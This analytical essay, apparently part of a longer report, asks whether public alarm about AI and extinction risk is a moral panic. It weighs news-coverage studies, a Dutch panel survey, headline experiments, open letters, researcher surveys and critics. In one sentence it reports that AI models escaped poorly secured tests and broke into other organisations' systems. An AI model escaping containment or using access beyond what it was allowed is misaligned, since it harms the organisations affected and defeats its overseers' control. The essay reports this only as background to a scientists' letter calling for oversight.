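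Fast and Horvitz use coverage in *The New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion because no comparable record goes back as far. Polls suggest that it is a poor one. Americans were about as pessimistic about AI in 2015 as in 1987, but between those dates the newspaper nearly stopped covering AI and then covered it heavily again. Its growing coverage of loss of control could still have matched a growing public fear, but the polls on human survival start too late to check.

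### Before and after ChatGPT

Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in British and American outlets declined after 2018, and suggested that the hype had peaked. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, coverage rose far above its 2018 level.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, slightly more than sixfold, though the abstract says tenfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

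The study measured tone with software that labels the kind of situation a word brings to mind. "Warn", for example, implies a speaker and something to warn about. The share of articles with at least one label connected with danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Combining those figures with the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month that mentioned some danger before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. That is more than a sevenfold rise, but nearly all of it comes from the growth in the total number of articles. If that total had stayed the same, the number mentioning danger would have risen by only about a fifth. Even that may be too high, because the later articles mentioned AI more often and so had more chances to include a word about danger. Danger's share of all labels rose from 1.76% to 2.19%.

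The type of danger changed more than the amount. Warnings became three times as common relative to other labels. Two annotators also read 400 sentences containing danger words, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the change came from particular abuses, such as fraud using chatbots. Vague references to the threat of AI roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. This is the best evidence that the news became more alarming, as well as more plentiful, in early 2023.

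*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found calmer coverage, with a mostly neutral to positive tone. It used software to sort 24,827 English-language articles by topic and rate their sentiment. The articles came from 703 outlets and dated from January 2018 to November 2023. Stories about business were the most favourable, while those about regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. The number of articles spiked around major product releases and policy debates.

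That positive tone comes partly from the sample. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which mainly distribute press releases, supplied 3,076 of the articles, or about one in eight. Companies use press releases to promote their own products, so these articles are a poor guide to what journalists think of AI.

Even so, the two studies are compatible. A report on a new chatbot can be upbeat overall and still quote someone who warns about cheating. A sentiment score for the whole article would be positive, but a count of danger words would include the warning.

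Most other research also finds that press coverage of AI has generally been favourable. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage had risen sharply and was largely positive about AI. In Germany, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that 86% of 2,240 articles published by three national newspapers between 2016 and 2021 presented AI favourably. Looking at more recent coverage, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found a mainly positive tone in the mainstream media, with criticism concentrated on ethics and security. The alarmist material, about job losses and geopolitical threats, came more from unverified sources.

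In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a writer whose book covers the backlash against social media companies describes the panic over AI as far more extreme than that backlash. Asked why, one AI journalist answers that few other technologies have a reputation for threatening human existence. Interviews like this can explain why frightening stories get written, but not what share of the coverage they make up. Readers are also likely to remember headlines about the end of humanity better than headlines about quarterly earnings, which would make the coverage seem more alarming than it is.

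### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Stories about existential risk seem to be a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Risks to society came up in 50.6% of the articles and legal or rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. Right-leaning outlets gave them the most attention, mentioning them in 9.1% of articles.

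That share is a single figure, so it can't show whether extinction stories came in a burst. Testing for volatility would require monthly counts from before the open letters of spring 2023 to at least 2025. Ryazanov and colleagues' data end on 31 May 2023, so they include at most the first reaction to the statement on extinction risk.

### The Dutch test

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the press had started a moral panic about AI. They followed Dutch news coverage of ChatGPT and the opinions of a panel of Dutch adults through most of 2023. They cite Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five attributes of a moral panic and the psychologist Amy Orben's theory that each new technology sets off the same cycle of alarm. If the theory held, coverage should have grown and turned more negative, public opinion should have followed,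 and people who saw the most negative coverage should have become the most negative.

The news sample contained 2,056 articles published from January to October 2023 by eight national newspapers, their websites and three online-only outlets. The researchers machine-translated every sentence that named ChatGPT into English, then used a language model to classify its attitude to ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. On 100 sentences that a person also classified, the agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

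For the survey, the researchers recruited 2,216 people and asked which news outlets they used. They contacted these people again four times between January and October. After some people dropped out and the researchers removed careless respondents, 750 remained with complete data.

Dutch press coverage of ChatGPT increased at first and then gradually declined over the year. Its overall tone showed no trend, though the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose. On this evidence, the coverage did not become more hostile to ChatGPT and, if anything, became calmer.

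People who had heard of ChatGPT used seven-point scales to say how large an effect it would have on society and whether it would make society worse or better.

| Survey, 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect (7 = large) | Direction of effect (7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

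Dubèl and colleagues conclude that respondents came to expect a smaller and slightly more positive effect on society, even though the average expected size of the effect rose from 4.83 to 5.11. The results differ because their statistical models predict each answer partly from the same person's previous answer, so the winter answers serve only as a starting point and the trend is measured from the spring. From then on, the expected effect shrank a little and opinions improved.

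The winter figures show a change in opinion that the models leave out. The average opinion of ChatGPT's effect worsened by 0.26 points between the first two surveys, then returned to its starting level by the autumn. This follows the pattern of a spike and fade. The worsening coincided with the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, both in March.

The dip was also very small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary around the average. Some of it may reflect a change in who was answering, because people who had only just heard of ChatGPT joined the group each time. These newcomers probably don't account for the whole dip, since those who joined in spring would have needed to average about 2.5 to produce it by themselves. It is hard to see a quarter-point dip lasting a few months as a panic.

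Respondents leaned towards pessimism, with an average score below the neutral 4 in all four surveys. The Dutch public was mildly negative about ChatGPT when it first heard of it and remained so ten months later.

### Whether readers followed their newspapers

The most original part of the Dutch study is the link between the articles and the people. For each respondent, Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much coverage of a given tone that person was likely to have seen:

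exposure = sum over all outlets of (days per week the person uses the outlet × number of articles about ChatGPT × tone of those articles)

The articles came from the four weeks before each survey, so that the coverage preceded the opinion. Exposure to negative coverage is calculated the same way, but with the share of negative sentences in place of overall tone. Suppose someone reads one newspaper six days a week and another only on Saturdays. If the first printed 10 articles about ChatGPT with 30% negative sentences, it adds 6 × 10 × 0.3 = 18. If the second printed 40 articles with 10% negative sentences, it adds 1 × 40 × 0.1 = 4. The reader's total is 22, mostly from the first paper, because they read it more often, even though it printed fewer articles about ChatGPT.

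Exposure did help predict who learned that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. These estimates hold age, education, social media use and several other traits constant.

Exposure to news coverage did not predict people's opinions of AI. The estimated effect on opinion was −0.01 standard deviations for negative coverage, with a standard error of 0.04, and 0.04 standard deviations for positive coverage. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would lie just outside the margin of error, so the study rules out a strong influence, provided its measure of exposure is accurate.

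That measure is crude because it assumes that someone who opens a newspaper reads its articles about ChatGPT, and it relies on reading habits that people reported once, at the start. Random errors of this sort make real effects look smaller. But the measure did detect an effect on awareness, so it can't be worthless.

A more serious problem is that comparing heavy and light readers of different outlets would miss any influence that reached everyone. If alarming stories spread from newspapers to television, social media and conversations at work, people who never opened a newspaper could have become as worried as those who read one daily. The comparison would then find no difference between them.

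Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for the lack of a panic over ChatGPT. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mostly affects the jobs of highly skilled workers, who make less sympathetic victims than children do. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technology with less drama. Or the panic may not have happened yet, because few children were using chatbots in 2023. The public reaction in 2025 to reports of suicides linked to chatbots fits the third explanation best.

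The study's finding of no moral panic is convincing within its narrow limits. It covers one country for ten months, starting after ChatGPT's launch, and its panel was not a random sample. Respondents answered questions about ChatGPT, not AI risk, so someone who liked the chatbot but feared its successors would have counted as satisfied. The software analysed only sentences that named ChatGPT, which excluded general warnings about AI.

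The study also has no direct measure of hostility or consensus. Respondents weren't asked whom they blamed. The spread of their answers, a rough indicator of whether they were coming to agree, hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 1.35 in the winter and 1.33 in the autumn. The study is a good test of whether opinion became more negative as coverage continued, and in the Netherlands it didn't.

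### Experiments with extinction messages

In experiments, researchers choose what people see, so they don't have to guess who read what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of extinction messages, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, as some critics of that talk believe.

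The three online studies ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, plus 1,500 from the United Kingdom. Everyone outside the control group saw five headlines with their opening lines. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only their content differed.

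The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
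| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was proportionally smaller and was not significant after the correction. The studies found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. The only result suggesting distraction, a drop in the expected impact of those harms, fell just short of significance in Study 2 and was absent in Study 3. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

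This supports treating general concern and extinction concern separately, since news about extinction can raise one without lowering the other. It is weaker evidence about alarm, because participants rated what AI could do rather than how worried they were, and they did so immediately after reading. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of extinction risks, showed each of 350 Americans one of seven real news items (50 people per item). The increase in average concern about extinction from AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, ranged from 0.7 points for a Fox News video to 1.5 points for items from CNN and *The Economist*. The average estimate of the chance of human extinction also rose, by 4 to 11 percentage points.

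These effects look bigger than the ones Hoes and Gilardi found, but the design exaggerates them. The same people answered before and after, and the write-up describes no control group. People who rate their concern, watch a video about AI wiping out humanity and then answer the same question again can easily guess what the survey is for. The group suggests that outlets people trust have more influence, since fewer participants trusted Fox News than the others. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video was about the White House's response to worries about AI, while *The Economist*'s was about how to stop AI "going rogue".

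*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested much greater exposure. In March 2026 an audience at Harvard attended about an hour of talk, discussion and questions on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and after. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unhindered, at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it.

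There was again no comparison group, the audience had chosen to hear the case, and the speaker was one of the researchers. Even so, 61% gave the same answer at the end as at the beginning. Those who changed their answers were mostly newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

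Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimate also tended to become more confident, which they take as a sign of updated beliefs rather than mere confusion. That may be right, but a good sales pitch would have the same effect. The difference between newcomers and experts is more useful, because if a message works mainly on people who haven't heard it before, its effect on the public should shrink as the idea becomes familiar.

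By the time of the 2024 experiments, people in the control group had lived through more than a year of headlines about AI, some of them about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, and the earliest ones, in 2023, could have had a larger effect.

These results are consistent with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about extinction did poorly. A headline can persuade people that AI might be dangerous and still interest them less than a headline about their jobs.

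### Hearing about a risk and worrying about it

News seems to be better at making people aware of AI than at changing how they feel about it. The Dutch results and a comparison of two American series on extinction both point that way.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of respondents who mention AI when asked, in an open-ended question, to name three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023 and has kept rising since, to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026.

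In YouGov's polls, the share of people worried about AI ending the human race was almost the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023. But the share who thought of AI unprompted at least doubled over roughly the same three years.

The comparison is rough. The Existential Risk Observatory surveys about 300 people at a time through Prolific, whose users may follow technology more closely than most Americans. A smaller share of Americans chose AI in YouGov's August 2025 poll, even though the poll listed it as an option. The group puts little weight on the 34% figure alone. It also ran no survey between April 2024 and December 2025, so it could have missed the dip that YouGov found in late 2024. Still, the last increase, of ten points, is larger than sampling error.

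The group thinks faster progress in AI and heavy coverage of rogue AI agents in the summer of 2026 may have caused the latest rise. That is plausible, but five readings are too few to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the events themselves.

### Why a burst of coverage is not a burst of alarm

The same difficulty arises when using press coverage to measure public feeling. Reporters write about AI when something happens and stop when it is no longer new. Readers can stay worried after the coverage ends, or ignore it while it lasts. During the American drug panic, magazine coverage peaked three years before public concern did.

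Events after ChatGPT's launch also show that a surge in coverage is not itself a surge in worry. Coverage surged at once, but the polls that Pew and Monmouth took that winter found no clear rise in general concern, so for at least two months coverage was up and worry was not. Pew recorded a jump in concern later. The coverage could have raised concern slowly, or the public could have been reacting to the more powerful systems and public warnings that came in the spring.

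News may still create alarm under some conditions, as Fan's study of the drug panic suggests. That effect was on the priority the public gave to drugs. The Dutch researchers did not measure priority, so the two findings don't conflict. Years of heavy AI coverage, however, have not had a comparable effect.

News coverage adds a little to the polls as evidence for the concern criterion. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, there was far more coverage, and a somewhat larger share of it was about danger. The volume of coverage is also clearly volatile, with a peak in 2018, a much higher one in 2023 and smaller spikes around individual events. But nobody has shown that the tone rises and falls with the volume. In the Netherlands, the only place where researchers tracked both after the launch, the number of stories rose and fell while their overall tone did not change.

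## What scientists, executives and politicians have said

Similar public statements came before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. The people who organise them are claims-makers in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense. In a short-lived panic, such statements should come close together and then stop, so their dates are another test of volatility.

### Open letters since 2015

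The table lists the main collective statements about AI in general. It leaves out letters about single uses of the technology, such as weapons.

| Date | Statement | Signatories | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Letter on research priorities | 11,251 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | 5,720 | Planning for risks in line with their expected impact |
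| March 2023 | Pause letter | 31,810 | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | More than 350 at release | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 134,015 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | About 40 organisations and over 100 individuals | 33 principles, including criminal liability for some executives |
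| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | 1,171 employees of AI companies | US support for international tools to slow AI development |
| October 2026 | Letter on containing AI systems | About 400 scientists | An international body to oversee safety standards |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, organised the first three and the superintelligence statement, and took a leading part in the Pro-Human declaration. FLI's signature totals include people who signed long after release.

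In the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories expressed mild concern. They called the potential benefits of AI "huge", asked for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reported that the letter had over 70 signatories on 11 January. The list grew to include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

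Existential risk appeared two years later, at a conference in California described in Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The 21st of the 23 principles in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) states that AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who expected the impact to be tiny could have signed that without being worried about AI.

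The tone changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders". It called on companies to pause for six months and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not.

Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement blamed no one and proposed no measures, which made it easier for the people building AI to sign. Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*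 (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them.

The signatories of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, included people from well outside the field, such as Prince Harry and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress. The statement calls for a "prohibition", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent signatory, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Decoder, *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*).

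In 2026 the signatories became even more varied. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) lists trade unions, evangelical leaders and progressive campaigners as supporters of the Pro-Human declaration. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists parents' groups and campaigns to pause AI. Many of the declaration's principles concern children, jobs and corporate power, so support for it is only partial evidence of concern about extinction.

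In July 2026, AI company employees warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked for the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

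The same year, online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers led a blunter appeal, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which called for a global slowdown through international agreements.

The October letter made narrower requests. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), scientists from 34 countries wanted companies to initially isolate new models from outside networks, and they wanted a registry of serious security incidents. They wrote the letter after AI models had escaped poorly secured tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

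### One burst or several

Public appeals have recurred, with two busy periods. Two of the statements came out within ten weeks in spring 2023, and four within twelve months from October 2025. Smaller appeals came in between. In October 2023 FLI and the youth group Encode Justice asked for AI licensing, and in February 2024 FLI joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in a letter that covered AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

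The answer would have looked different at the end of 2024. No comparable statement appeared between January 2017 and March 2023, so the two letters of 2023 could have passed for a single outburst. The pause letter also drew most of its signatures early. It had more than 30,000 after six months, according to Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and gained fewer than 2,000 after that. The superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 signatures in the month of its release and has since more than doubled that number.

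Some of this persistence is due to the organisers. FLI was involved in five of the eight statements. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, is also delivering the creators' signatures to lawmakers. A permanent campaign group can publish a letter every year whether or not anyone else has become more worried. *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to explain that way, because more than a thousand people signed a public warning about their own industry's work.

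### What AI researchers expect

People choose whether to sign open letters, so repeated surveys are a better guide to expert opinion. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In more recent surveys, the group has also asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

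| Researchers' estimates | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, median | | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, mean | | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI, median | | 10% | 10% |
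| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control AI, mean | | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The 2016 figure comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and the rest from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2022 and 2023 surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT and both letters of spring 2023 came out between them. By the later survey, researchers expected human-level AI much sooner, but their estimates of the chance of disaster had not risen.

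The two direct questions about extinction are the best test. Only about 150 people answered each of them in 2022, so the margin of error for the change in each mean is around four points. The surveys could have missed a small increase, but not one as large as Pew's 14 points. The mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, which is probably too large a change to be chance. But the answers about extinction did not fall with it, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried.

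Concern was also well established among researchers before the public became alarmed. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, and nearly all of that rise had happened by the 2022 survey.

The level of the estimates is less reliable than the trend. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If so, the 2023 headlines should have drawn more of them into the survey and raised the estimates, which makes the flat result more convincing. The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked.

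Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Critics quoted in the article object that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also signed the 2015 letter. But a sympathetic questioner who asks the same questions each time is more likely to distort the measured level of concern than to hide a sudden rise in it.

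A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, still listed the 2024 results of the main survey series as forthcoming, so the series can't show how researchers reacted to the faster progress and security incidents of 2026.

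### How far the warnings reached governments

The idea that AI is an existential threat reached senior politicians quickly in 2023. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 list many AI risks but not the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech. By then, according to FLI's press release that month, Congress had held hearings on large-scale AI risks and the White House had called emergency meetings.

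Individual speeches and hearings show that the warnings reached governments, but not whether interest lasted. Measuring that would require yearly counts of how often legislators mentioned catastrophe or extinction. Counting every mention of AI would be too broad, because most debates about AI in schools or hospitals don't concern either one.

Politicians returned to the subject in autumn 2025, when California passed a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and a separate law on chatbots and suicide. In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of FLI and asked for practical solutions. These episodes are about a year apart and concern different dangers, so they don't amount to a trend, but they suggest that politicians did not lose interest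 after 2023.

### Whether officials and experts agree

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of the British panic over mugging, Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that officials and experts in a moral panic speak "with one voice" about how bad the problem is, what causes it and what to do. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require much less, so a case that doesn't meet Hall's standard can still be a moral panic by theirs.

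The extinction statement came closest to consensus because it left out causes and remedies. But LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, did not sign it, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted, and neither did any of Meta's leaders. He also did not sign the October 2026 letter, and has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures. Meta's position has shifted more than his, since several of its senior researchers signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

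Ordinary researchers disagree much more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, conducted after the campaign for a pause, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. More than half thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of these same researchers gave human extinction a 5% or 10% chance, so they can't have thought the concern was baseless.

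Officials are also divided. Four days before the October 2026 letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The White House had just agreed on voluntary commitments with six AI and chip companies, and the scientists' main complaint was that such commitments were not enough.

By Hall's standard, there is no elite consensus about AI risk. In the mugging panic, judges, police and editors described the same threat and demanded the same response. Well-known experts have disagreed publicly for years about how dangerous AI is, and those who agree on the danger often want different responses.

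### The people who call it a panic

Critics of these warnings are what Goode and Ben-Yehuda call counter-claims-makers. Grady and Castro (2023) made the historical case against them in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in May 2023. They described a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which people at first trust a new technology, fears rise to a peak of hysteria and then fade as the technology becomes familiar, and the alarmists move on to something else.

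Grady and Castro have good historical examples. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder, and a doctor at Heidelberg blamed it for tooth decay. Nineteenth-century papers reported boys running away from home after reading cheap novels. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from making records because it thought recordings would destroy their jobs. Grady and Castro argue that if people have so often been wrongly sure that a new technology would ruin society, certainty that AI will do so is weak evidence. They therefore advised politicians to hold off on new rules until the hysteria passed.

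But a list of technologies that frightened people and proved harmless can't show how often such fears are wrong, because it leaves out the cases in which the critics were right. The examples are also all creative media. Much of the alarm about them came from rivals such as scribes and live musicians, while some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it.

The theory is also vague about timing. For printing, Grady and Castro start the cycle with a 15th-century abbot who defended hand copying and place the height of hysteria between 1863 and 1897. Almost any poll result would be compatible with a cycle that can take four centuries. They predicted more specifically that fear would subside as the public got used to generative AI. Gallup's figures seemed to support this in 2024 and 2025, but concern then rose again. Pew's figures have stayed near their 2023 level.

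In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper for the Abundance Institute, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) criticise rhetoric that frightens politicians into rules that could stop useful inventions. They concede that AI can do real harm and that many critics are level-headed. One of their examples is an essay in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an international ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Another writer they quote proposed a "Butlerian Jihad", after the war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In June 2023 *Time* advertised an AI story on its cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY".

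These examples show that extreme claims reached respectable magazines, but they are much weaker evidence about the public, because most are opinion pieces chosen for being extreme. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also say that existential risk gets most of the attention, but it ranked near the bottom in the study of news from 27 countries. They count calls for sweeping regulation as a sign of panic, which doesn't distinguish people who have good evidence for a ban from people who have none.

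Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the fear helps the industry. He argues that AI executives draw attention to harms that haven't happened yet, whereas tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence of harm. This focus, he says, makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they build. He points out that executives who signed the pause letter, including Elon Musk, did not pause. Von der Leyen spoke of extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

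The argument explains why people would describe their own product as a threat to civilisation, which the other two papers don't. It is less good at explaining why academics signed, or why there was a letter in 2015, before the AI Act existed. Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of a plan, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed a useful story and adopted it. Extinction headlines did not consistently distract readers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but a politician with a crowded agenda might react differently.

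The two think tanks expect the warnings to lead to too much regulation, while AlgorithmWatch sees them leading to too little. Of these critics, only Grady and Castro make an argument that depends on public worry spiking and then fading, and their prediction hasn't come true so far.

### Who gains

Grady and Castro say that alarm attracts funding, and sometimes it has. Four days after the 2015 letter calling for more research, Musk promised $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In early 2026 FLI began an advertising campaign about AI with a budget of up to $8 million. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn also has an interest on the other side, as he was an early investor in DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Executives who warn about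 AI may get credit for being responsible, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would spare them the disadvantage of stopping alone.

The critics have interests too. AI companies would benefit if governments took the two think tanks' advice and held back on regulation. AlgorithmWatch works on the present-day harms of automated decisions and competes with extinction campaigners for the attention of the same officials. Because every side has interests, knowing about them is a reason to check each claim but doesn't help identify who is exaggerating.

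### Whether the statements came before the worry

If open letters had caused the public's worry, polls should have risen after them. Some did.

| Statement | Poll | Last reading before | First reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both letters of spring 2023 | Pew, more concerned than excited | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
| Both letters of spring 2023 | YouGov, Britons naming AI as a likely cause of extinction | 7% (February 2022) | 17% (mid-2023) |
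| Extinction statement | YouGov, Americans concerned about extinction from AI | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
| Superintelligence statement | YouGov, Americans concerned about extinction from AI | 43% (June 2025) | 45% (spring 2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier | Quinnipiac, more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Only the first two of the five rows fit the idea that the letters frightened people. Worry has also risen without a new major statement. Americans' concern about extinction grew between December 2024 and June 2025, though the most recent major letter dated from May 2023. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, taken before either of that year's letters, worry about human survival was also higher than in 2015.

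Even when public concern rises after a letter, the rise may have another cause. GPT-4 came out between Pew's two polls, and the pause letter was a response to GPT-4. A powerful new product can alarm scientists and the public separately, and the scientists may be quicker to publish. Public concern can also influence campaigners. The Center for AI Safety's press release for the extinction statement cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so at least some campaigners were already using public worry to support their case.

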